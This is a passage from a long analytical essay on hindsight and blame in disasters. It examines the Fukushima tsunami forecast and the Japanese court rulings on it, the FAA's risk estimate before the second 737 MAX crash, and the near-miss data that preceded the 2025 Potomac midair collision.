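Some civil courts have since found fault with the victims. In 2022 one court put victims' share of the fault at 30%. In 2024 an appeal court refused damages to the families of seven students who died, and called the students incautious for staying indoors, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024). If the risk of staying in bed was anywhere near 1 in 25,000, few people would have called it incautious before the buildings fell.

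## Fukushima and the Japanese nuclear regulator

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Seawater disabled the emergency power supply, the cooling stopped, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had had an official forecast of large tsunamis for almost nine years, whereas the experts at L'Aquila had only a few months of small tremors to interpret. Japanese inquiries and courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the forecast justifies blame.

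### The 2002 forecast

The forecast appeared in July 2002 in the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002), a long-term assessment by a government body that brings together leading seismologists. It covers an 800 km ocean trench off Japan's Pacific coast. Earthquakes of about magnitude 8 had caused deadly tsunamis there in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or once every 133 years on average. If such earthquakes strike at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

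1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 0.20.

One such earthquake breaks about 200 km of the trench, a quarter of its length. Any particular stretch therefore breaks about once every 530 years on average, and the chance that it breaks within a 30-year period is about 6%.

None of the three earthquakes had struck off Fukushima. The seismologists included that stretch because the plate boundary has the same basic structure along the whole trench. Many people doubted this reasoning at the time, as a 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment, on the website of the Courts of Japan, describes in detail. Before the assessment came out, disaster officials in the Cabinet Office objected that it was too weak a basis for heavy spending. They would have preferred not to publish it, and they got a sentence added to the preface warning that the data were scarce. In March 2003 the Headquarters itself graded the forecast's reliability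 C, or "somewhat low", for both location and probability, but A for the size of the earthquake. In 2006 the government's Central Disaster Management Council left the stretch off Fukushima out of its planning, over the objections of some of its experts.

In a 2004 survey by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that these earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that they could not happen off Fukushima. Some researchers also doubted whether the 1611 tsunami belonged on the list, because it might have started near Hokkaido or been caused by an undersea landslide.

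These doubts lower the forecast without making it negligible. Leaving out 1611 cuts the 30-year chance for one stretch from about 6% to 4%, and multiplying by 0.6 as well leaves about 2%. The chance of such an earthquake causing a meltdown was lower, because most earthquakes on that stretch would not flood the plant. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. In 2004 a TEPCO subsidiary estimated the chance of a wave at least that high at just under 1 in 100,000 per year. Its second estimate, delivered only after the accident, was just under 1 in 10,000. The method was still experimental, and the tenfold difference between two estimates by the same company suggests that very little was known about the risk.

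In November 2011 the government's seismologists raised their estimate of the chance of such an earthquake anywhere along the trench within 30 years from 20% to 30%, according to The Japan Times (2011). Counting the new earthquake as a fourth in about 400 years gives 26%, so most of this rise is ordinary learning from experience. As Hedden would point out, the disaster is also a good reason to trust the 2002 assessment more than before. But when TEPCO and NISA had to decide, the estimate was 20% and experts were split 60 to 40.

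### What TEPCO calculated and what NISA knew

TEPCO designed the plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres and raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The new figure came from a method that the civil engineers' society had published a few months before the government's forecast. The emergency generators were on the ground floors and in the basements of buildings with no protection against a wave higher than the site. The High Court found that water only about a metre above ground level could have cut off all power. An 11-metre wave could therefore cause a meltdown, even though a 9-metre wave would cause only minor problems.

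In September 2006 the government's Nuclear Safety Commission issued a new design guide, which required plants to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected, even an extremely rare one. NISA told the power companies to recheck their plants against the guide. TEPCO's engineers concluded that they could not ignore the 2002 forecast, partly because experts who had worked on it would be reviewing the results for NISA.

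In February 2008 they presented slides at a meeting that TEPCO's president attended. The slides raised the expected wave height to at least 7.7 metres and included proposals such as sealing doors and other openings in the buildings. Nobody asked about tsunamis. That spring, the subsidiary used a computer model to simulate the 1896 earthquake happening off Fukushima, varying the details to find the worst case. The highest wave was 15.7 metres, at the southern end of the site. On the eastern side, in front of the reactors, the water reached only 9.3 metres.

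On 10 June the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. The figure astonished everyone in the room. Keeping the water out would require either a wall about 10 metres high, built on ground 10 metres above sea level, or a breakwater and a wall of about 3 metres. When asked about the forecast, an engineer told Muto that nobody had given clear grounds for it but that scientists could not rule it out. Muto wanted more detail on the probabilities, on permits for a breakwater and on ways to protect the equipment.

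On 31 July he decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast, which would take about three years. Until then, TEPCO would use the society's existing method, which left out this kind of earthquake off Fukushima. At Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai Daini plant further south, someone asked whether it was really all right to put things off like this. The company went along with TEPCO's plan for the official recheck but also started work on its own plant, and by September 2009 it had built an embankment and fitted flood doors and shutters. In February 2009 a TEPCO manager told the company's top executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked who thought so or why.

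NISA learned very little of this. In its interim report to NISA on 31 March 2008, TEPCO mentioned the 2002 forecast only to say that the shaking from such earthquakes would have little effect on the site. The head of NISA's earthquake-safety section said he first saw the tsunami estimates on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. He recalled telling TEPCO that it needed to respond quickly if the numbers were right. TEPCO later pointed out that the government had not ordered any immediate action.

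An order on 7 March would have made no difference, because TEPCO could not have built a sea wall in the four days before the tsunami. The case against NISA rests on its conduct in earlier years. In August 2002, days after the forecast came out, NISA told TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that an earthquake off Fukushima could cause, but it gave way when TEPCO resisted. Lawsuits by evacuees later brought this to light. TEPCO did not have the calculation done until 2008.

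### The parliamentary commission and regulatory capture

TEPCO said after the accident that nobody could have foreseen it. After 900 hours of hearings, a ten-member commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", as quoted by Banks in *The Fukushima accident*. It called the accident "manmade" and the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It thought the root causes lay in organisations and rules rather than in the competence of any individual, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Report*.

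Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) reports the commission's finding that NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission went along with TEPCO's failure to take precautions, either postponing safety measures on purpose or putting their own organisations' interests first.

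This part of the report does not depend much on hindsight, because a regulator that lets a company hold back a calculation like this for almost three years is doing its job badly whether or not a tsunami comes. Regulatory capture also weakens the excuse that the regulator did not know, since a regulator reluctant to upset a company has a motive not to insist on answers.

The commission's claim that all the causes were foreseeable is more doubtful. The 2002 assessment forecast an earthquake with a tsunami magnitude of about 8.2, and the actual earthquake measured 9.1. On this scale, a difference of 0.9 means roughly 22 times as much energy. People could have foreseen a wave that would flood the site, but the records do not show that anyone expected one this large.

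### The Supreme Court and the wall that nobody built

Evacuees sued the state as well as TEPCO. In 2017 the Fukushima District Court held that both could have used the 2002 assessment to foresee the danger, and called the government's inaction "extremely unreasonable", according to The Japan Times' *Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster* (2017). The Sendai High Court agreed in 2020. It found that the responsible minister could have learned by the end of 2002 that a tsunami might rise above the site, simply by having TEPCO do the calculation, and that he should have ordered precautions by the end of 2006.

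On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling by three votes to one. It was deciding four cases together, and high courts had found against the state in three of them, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. The majority considered only whether an order would have prevented the accident. They did not decide whether the minister could have foreseen the tsunami or should have acted. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) gives their reasoning as follows.

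Before 2011, Japanese plants protected themselves from tsunamis by keeping the whole site dry, so if the minister had ordered precautions, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to stop the tsunami it had calculated. In that calculation, the water came over the south-east side of the site and was at most 2.6 metres deep around the main buildings. The actual tsunami came over the east side as well and left up to 5.5 metres of water there. A wall designed for the calculated tsunami, even with some margin, would probably have let in a great deal of water from the actual one. Since the same accident could well have happened anyway, the state did not have to pay damages.

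A reviewer has to judge foreseeability without using the outcome, but she needs the outcome to judge avoidability, which is whether a precaution would have prevented the harm. Whether a given wall would have held depends on the actual wave, so the majority were right to use the size of the tsunami here. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that the minister would have ordered a wall and nothing else.

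Justice Mamoru Miura dissented on this point. Fukutake, writing as a lawyer for some of the evacuees, summarises his opinion in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees*. Miura considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to base regulation on, and thought the state should have prepared for the worst foreseeable tsunami, however rare. Engineers in Japan and abroad already knew how to make doors and other openings watertight, and doing so might have saved the emergency power supply. Fukutake adds that the Blayais plant in France had sealed important rooms after a flood, and that the Japanese plants Tokai Daini and Hamaoka had sealed some of theirs.

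Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who voted with the majority, thought this was hindsight. He wrote that before the accident no expert seemed to have seriously argued for protection beyond a sea wall, and that the idea came from "current knowledge that developed after the Accident". He compared the state to a hospital that lacks equipment no other hospital has bought either.

Records from before the accident partly contradict him. In slides from February 2008, TEPCO proposed better seals on buildings, and its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) lists making buildings watertight among the measures it took after the civil engineers published their method in 2002. But the slides concerned a wave of about 7.7 metres, which would have flooded only the seawater pumps on lower ground. The High Court later found that the work at Tokai Daini was inadequate as waterproofing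 and that the purpose of the doors at Hamaoka was unclear. Engineers clearly knew about watertight doors, but it is much less certain that anyone would have ordered ones that could withstand 5.5 metres of water.

The burden of proof probably decided the case. Because the state had not shown otherwise, the Sendai court had presumed that precautions would have worked, but the Supreme Court refused to presume this. Neither side could prove much, since NISA never ordered a design. This gives regulators an incentive to order nothing, because a court then has to guess what they would have ordered, and the more extreme the disaster, the easier it is to argue that nothing would have helped. Judging a regulator by what was customary has a similar flaw. A hospital can point to other hospitals, but NISA supervised every nuclear plant in Japan, so it had partly created the custom itself.

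Kanno himself found both TEPCO and the state "excessively slow" to examine the forecast. He thought the state should bear the most responsibility for helping the victims, whether or not it was negligent. His comments are a good reason not to read the ruling as a finding that NISA did its job.

### The rulings since 2022

Evacuees can win compensation from TEPCO without proving negligence because Japanese nuclear plant operators are strictly liable for nuclear damage. To win against the state they must prove fault, and they have kept losing those claims since the Supreme Court's decision. In August 2026, a group of 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the government (nuclear-news, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). On 2 September, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to some of 221 other evacuees,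 but cleared the state on the grounds that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026). The plaintiffs said they would appeal. In late October, the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 residents a total of ¥63 million, or roughly ¥300,000 each (Edaily, *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상*, 2026).

TEPCO's executives also faced criminal charges. The Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two others of negligence in 2019, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals final in March 2025, after one of the three had died. Shareholders separately sued five former directors on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO ¥13 trillion, about $94 billion. According to *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022), the court said the four could have prevented the disaster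 by taking the scientific data more seriously. The court found the fifth director equally at fault, but he owed nothing because his failure began only in July 2010, too late for precautions to have made a difference.

In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the whole award. It accepted that the directors did not have to foresee the actual tsunami, only one slightly higher than the site. It also accepted that leading seismologists had produced the 2002 assessment and that power companies should respect it. But it held that the directors had not had firm enough grounds to expect such a wave. It relied on doubts that people had raised before the accident, including the C grades and the Cabinet Office's objection.

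### Where the disagreement lies

The table shows how each body answered the questions of foreseeability, duty and avoidability.

| | Could they have foreseen a tsunami above the site? | Did they have to act? | Would acting have prevented the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary commission, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sendai High Court, 2020 (state) | Yes, by the end of 2002 | Yes, by the end of 2006 | Presumably |
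| Supreme Court majority, 2022 (state) | Not decided | Not decided | Not shown |
| Justice Miura, 2022 (state) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Tokyo District Court, 2022 (directors) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for four of the five |
| Tokyo High Court, 2025 (directors) | Not firmly enough | No | Not by watertight doors alone |

The Supreme Court and the commission disagree much less than they seem to, because the commission condemned how NISA and TEPCO had behaved, while the court decided whether the state's inaction had caused the damage. NISA could have neglected its duty even if the tsunami would have wrecked the plant anyway. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), Shinsuke Toyonaga, a lawyer who knows nuclear litigation well, complained that the court should have given a view on the 2002 assessment. Because it did not, lower courts could continue to disagree about foreseeability.

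That disagreement is mostly about how much evidence creates a duty, since both courts agreed that the danger was possible. In one judgment included in the documents of MEXT (2026), Japan's education and science ministry, the judges accepted that the 2002 assessment had some scientific basis and that calculating a tsunami from it was reasonable, but they called the tsunami foreseeable only to a low and abstract degree. In another, the court concluded that TEPCO and the minister could have foreseen a wave higher than the site.

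The High Court's answer in 2025 depended on the precaution it had in mind. It reasoned that if a tsunami could flood the site at any moment, nobody could responsibly run the reactors during the years it would take to build a wall, so a duty to act would have been a duty to shut the plant down. TEPCO would also have had to close the sister plant, Fukushima Daini, which would have flooded too according to the same calculation. The evidence had to be strong enough to justify both closures to everyone they affected, including people who cared more about the electricity supply.

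The Hand formula supports the court on the shutdown. The two plants generated about 23% of the electricity used in TEPCO's region, or roughly 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Fuel for replacement power would have cost at least ¥6 more per kilowatt-hour, or about ¥400 billion a year. The District Court put TEPCO's losses from the accident at ¥13.3 trillion, so a shutdown was worth the money only if the yearly chance of such a disaster was above about 3%. Even the 2002 assessment put the yearly chance of the earthquake off Fukushima at 0.2%.

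But the formula gives a different answer for each precaution. At 1 in 100,000 per year, the estimate TEPCO had in 2008, the expected loss was about ¥130 million a year. At 1 in 10,000, it was ¥1.3 billion. These sums leave out much of the harm to the evacuees, of whom more than 22,600 had still not returned by May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Losses of this size could plausibly have justified stronger doors and a spare generator on higher ground, though perhaps not a 10-metre wall. The High Court dismissed watertight doors on their own because, with water several metres deep, engineers of the time would have wanted a wall too. That may be true of the engineers, but it does not show that TEPCO's only options were to close two power stations or wait three years for a study.

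The cheapest step NISA could have taken was to insist on the calculation it had asked for in 2002. When TEPCO eventually ordered the calculation, its subsidiary completed it within months. Even a very small chance of a meltdown justified that expense. NISA's decision to back down is therefore easier to condemn than its failure to order a seawall, even though no court could say that the calculation alone would have saved the plant.

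### Are disasters usually foreseeable?

Some scholars think that cases like this are typical and that people worry too much about hindsight. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on accidents in Britain for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that most disasters have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which warning signs build up that do not fit what the organisation believes about its risks. People miss these signs because the information is scattered among departments, they are busy with some other danger, or they dismiss complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan in Wales, local officials wrote to the coal board about the danger a heap of coal waste posed to a school, years before the heap slid onto the school in 1966 and killed 144 people.

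Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who taught at Harvard Business School, made a similar argument about leaders in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). A predictable surprise is an event that catches an organisation off guard even though it had the information to expect it. Leaders typically know that a problem exists and is getting worse, but fixing it would cost money now for an uncertain benefit later, and a small group gains from leaving things as they are. One of their main examples is the weak security at American airports before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Government auditors had criticised it for years, while airlines resisted the cost of improving it.

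If they are right, appeals to hindsight bias can protect the wrong people. An official who avoids asking difficult questions has no awkward answers in his files. After the disaster, he can truthfully say that he did not know, and add that everything looks obvious in retrospect. A review that considers only what he knew would then treat him better than a colleague who asked for the calculation and struggled with the answer.

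Fukushima fits Turner's account closely. TEPCO's engineers knew of the 15.7-metre figure in the spring of 2008, Muto heard it in June, and NISA's head of earthquake safety saw it in March 2011. The executives who heard about a possible 14-metre tsunami in 2009 were meeting to discuss earthquakes, after one damaged another TEPCO plant in 2007. Many false alarms hid the warning at Pearl Harbor, but there were few other forecasts to hide this one. The Headquarters had only 18 forecasts when it graded them in 2003, and a nuclear regulator could have checked every one that concerned a plant.

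Both books are flawed because they start from disasters that happened. Turner's 84 reports came from inquiries into the causes of known accidents. Almost any large organisation has scattered information and ignored complaints, so an inquiry would probably find an incubation period even at a company that had been safe until a freak accident. To show that these signs predict disasters, Turner would have needed to look for them in organisations that had no disaster. Bazerman and Watkins's argument has the same flaw, since leaders routinely put off expensive fixes for uncertain problems, and most of those problems never make the news.

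Fukushima also fits their description less well than it seems to. The 2002 assessment treated the risk as constant, so the problem was not getting worse, and experts disagreed about whether it existed. If the forecast of a 6% chance in 30 years was accurate, about 94 of 100 plants with the same warning would go 30 years without the earthquake. A book about those 94 plants could present the managers who waited for more research as sensible people who had refused to panic.

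This objection refutes the claim that disasters are generally predictable, but it weakens Turner's account of how organisations lose track of what their own staff know much less. A regulator can require every company to submit, within a month of receiving it, any calculation that shows its reactors flooding. Such a rule would have cost TEPCO almost nothing, and it would be worth having even if 99 of every 100 calculated floods never happened.

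## The US aviation regulator before the 737 MAX crashes and the Potomac collision

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and runs the country's air traffic control, had different kinds of warning before two recent disasters. In December 2018 its engineers estimated that a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX would cause about 15 more crashes if nobody fixed it, and a MAX crashed three months later. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the FAA had records of thousands of close encounters around that airport but had not been using them to track the risk.

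### Before the first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software relied on that one sensor, so it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's approval. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

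At that point the FAA had no estimate of the danger and did not fully understand the system. It had at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in certification it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Its certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the crash, when some of them first saw how the whole system worked. The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021).

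Boeing knew more than the FAA about the risks of MCAS. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to react to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee found no evidence that it ever told the FAA.

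The main charge against the FAA over the Lion Air crash is that it did not look into the danger posed by MCAS. This resembles the case against Japan's nuclear regulator for not insisting on a tsunami calculation, although the FAA had no prompt as clear as the official forecast the Japanese regulator had. The FAA originally planned to review MCAS itself, which suggests that someone there thought the system deserved a closer look. The second crash needs a separate judgement, because by then the FAA had quantified the risk.

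### How the FAA arrived at 15 crashes

The FAA estimated the MAX's risk with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which it uses to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The calculation, dated 3 December 2018, covered an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The engineers assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to cope when MCAS activated wrongly, and that everyone on board would then die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. They estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, as The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports.

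The House Committee spread these crashes evenly over a fleet life of 30 years and wrote that the FAA was predicting one every two years. (Good Morning America gives the fleet life as about 45 years.) That average is misleading for 2018, when Boeing had not yet built most of the 4,800 aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and an average of about 400 aircraft would be flying until then. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, and each would fly for 30 years, the expected number of crashes in those seven months was

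15.4 × (400 × 7/12) ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.025,

or roughly a 1 in 40 chance of a crash. If the average aircraft would fly for only 15 years, the chance was about 1 in 20. One crash every two years would have meant about 1 in 4.

The estimate depends heavily on how often pilots can prevent a crash after a malfunction. If one malfunction in 100 ends in a crash, then 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 malfunctions, of which two or three would happen before July. The FAA was relying on each of those crews to save the aircraft. The table shows how the estimate changes if crews are less reliable.

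| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's figure) | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 46% |

The figure of 1 in 100 had little evidence to support it. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he chose the same figure for a different analysis after asking several FAA pilots, who gave wildly different answers. He settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He said that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". For the MAX, the FAA assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would react correctly within ten seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Boeing's test pilot had taken longer than ten seconds.

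### What the FAA did with the number

A result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines. The MAX estimate was 770 times that threshold, but the FAA had already issued an emergency directive on 7 November, telling crews to respond with an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a tail surface that moves without the pilots' command. The directive listed nine possible signs of the fault but did not mention MCAS, because an FAA manager had cut the only reference to it at the last minute.

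Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, replied that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would take longer to diagnose it. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training. Under pressure from airlines, Boeing described MCAS to them on 10 November. Pilots could therefore read about it within days, but reading about a system does little to prepare them to recognise its failure in ten seconds among several alarms.

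A review board at the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on 11 December, and the MAX kept flying. Boeing added nearly 150 aircraft to the fleet between the two crashes and aimed to have new software ready by 12 April. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again pushed the nose down on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

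The FAA had estimated only about a 1% chance of another crash by that date, so the crash is strong evidence that the estimate was far too low. A reviewer who had thought failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 4 equally likely should now be about 96% confident in the higher one. But officials in December did not have this evidence.

The FAA waited three more days before grounding the MAX, after China, Britain, France and many other countries had done so. On 12 March its acting head said the data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next day, Boeing showed officials that the two flight paths were alike and that a part from the wreckage was in a position where MCAS could activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. The inspector general later found that the FAA had waited for better data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests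 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

### The congressional findings and the FAA's defence

The House Committee blamed both Boeing's design and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. It argued that the regulatory system must be broken because an aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed twice in less than five months. Two crashes in such a young fleet are strong evidence that something was wrong with the aircraft and the rules, but they do not show what any particular official should have known. The committee's Republican leaders were more lenient, saying that the FAA had followed its process and had relied on assumptions that "we now know" it must re-evaluate (*Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, Air Freight News, 2020). This leaves open whether the FAA could have known in 2018 that those assumptions needed re-evaluation.

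Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. His own written answers undermine this defence, because in them he acknowledged that the FAA already knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had decided by 7 November that Boeing must change the design.

Dickson's better defence was that the FAA had made the estimate to help decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS, as FlightGlobal reported him saying. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. If the 1 in 100 figure was right, this reasoning was sound. A 2.5% chance of a crash that kills 190 people means about five expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the expected loss is about $200,000 per aircraft per year, much less than it costs an airline to keep a new jet on the ground. But if one crew in four would fail, the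 expected loss rises to about $5 million per aircraft per year, and grounding the fleet starts to look sensible.

The FAA's worst mistake in December was probably to rely on the 1 in 100 figure without testing it. It could have put a few dozen ordinary crews in simulators, triggered the fault without warning, and counted how many recovered. If a quarter of them had failed, officials would have known before Christmas that the figure was too low. Simulators might not have reproduced every alarm, but even a rough test would have been better than a guess, and it would have cost far less than a crash or a grounding.

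HSToday reports that the inspector general found the FAA's steps after the crashes consistent with its usual process. This is a limited defence, because the FAA wrote that process. The same review noted a lack of measured data on how crews perform, and the National Academies asked the FAA to start collecting it. The Academies' panel also found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel.

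It is also unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House Committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not say which senior leaders had seen it. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and other officials briefed the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, who later recalled that they called the Lion Air crash a "one-off". If he remembered correctly, the statement was wrong when they made it, like the claim in L'Aquila that there was no danger, because the FAA's engineers expected 15 more crashes without a fix. But DeFazio gave this account after the second crash. Bahrami may have believed what he said, in which case the failure was that nobody had told him about the estimate.

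### Close encounters over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and fell into the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, which the FAA had drawn along the river's east bank, across the path of aircraft approaching that runway. Air traffic controllers relied heavily on "visual separation", in which the helicopter's pilots look for the airliner and keep clear of it.

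The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a year later. The report includes these counts of encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024.

| Distance between the aircraft | Encounters | Share of 944,179 airline operations |
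|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1.6% |
| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 0.02% |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 0.009% |

The NTSB gives the last share as 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%, or about 9 in 100,000. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced the total of 15,214 six weeks after the collision, when she criticised the FAA for years of inaction. That total is less alarming than it sounds because it includes aircraft more than a kilometre apart whose pilots may have been watching each other the whole time. Radar records cannot show whether they were. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more worrying, and all involved an airliner coming in to land.

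This count means little unless we know how many such encounters other airports have. The best comparison in the NTSB's report uses a different measure, how often airliners' collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend. This happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. That ranking would have given an official who checked it in 2024 no reason to worry about Washington in particular.

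But the ranking is nearly useless for this danger. The system gives no such orders below 900 feet, to avoid constant false alarms near the ground, and the collision happened far below that height. The FAA's data-sharing programme had found some risk from helicopters near two bridges farther from the airport, but could not detect the same problem close to the runways. The ranking also covers conflicts with every kind of aircraft. Nobody can make a better comparison yet, because the FAA has no standard definition of "too close" to apply at every airport.

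### Who held the data and who raised the alarm

The FAA held almost all of the data. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The FAA also had radar tracks of helicopters flying too high, but had not used them to measure how often this happened. It did so after the collision and found that 260 of 523 flights along that part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

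The Army and the airline knew much less than the FAA. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme or ask the FAA for its figures, and its system for voluntary near-miss reports contained none from the Washington area. The pilots' and controllers' unions had not noticed an unusual risk either.

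Written reports of close calls were easy to miss. Pilots filed 16,116 safety reports about the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, and 85 of them, or about 1 in 190, described close calls with helicopters. (The match with the 85 closest radar encounters is a coincidence.) Among the mandatory reports controllers filed over 11 years, about 1 in 1,900 did. This looks like Wohlstetter's noise, but the FAA could have searched its databases for close encounters and mapped them. Analysts in 1941 could not have learned how likely an attack was by counting the reports that pointed to Hawaii.

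The airport's controllers had identified the danger without such a map. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers and helicopter operators formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 or removing the stretch beside the airport. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior FAA managers did not explain why nothing was done. The group also asked the FAA to mark areas of high collision risk on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because it used that term for dangers on the ground.

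The controllers had marked several hotspots, and the FAA's later map shows encounters clustering in several places, so nobody could have known which would be the site of the collision. But anyone with the chart and the approach angle for runway 33 could have worked out how little separation Route 4 allowed, without counting encounters. A helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and closer still if it strayed over the river. The FAA's own rules required it to review helicopter routes every year, and it could not show the NTSB that it had ever reviewed Route 4.

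Holding each helicopter until the runway's approach was clear would have been cheap. The 523 flights took place over 13 months, or about 480 a year. If each hold cost $1,000 in fuel and delay, the total would be about $480,000 a year. Valuing each of the 67 lives at $10 million puts the loss at $670 million, so the holds would be worth the money even if they prevented only one such collision in 1,400 years. The true cost would be lower because fewer than one in ten landings used runway 33, although busy controllers would have had one more thing to manage.

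### Why near misses reassure people

A few years without an accident are weak evidence that a rare disaster is unlikely. None of the 85 closest encounters ended in a collision, which may have made them seem safe. But if each had had a 1% chance of ending in one, all 85 would still have passed safely about 43% of the time. With that level of risk, the airport could expect a collision roughly every four years.

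People often treat such evidence as stronger than it is. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants, who included students and NASA staff and contractors, to rate a fictional manager who neglected a possible design problem on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the flaw ruined it, and in a third the flaw appeared but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. Participants showed outcome bias in the manager's favour, rating the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the failure.

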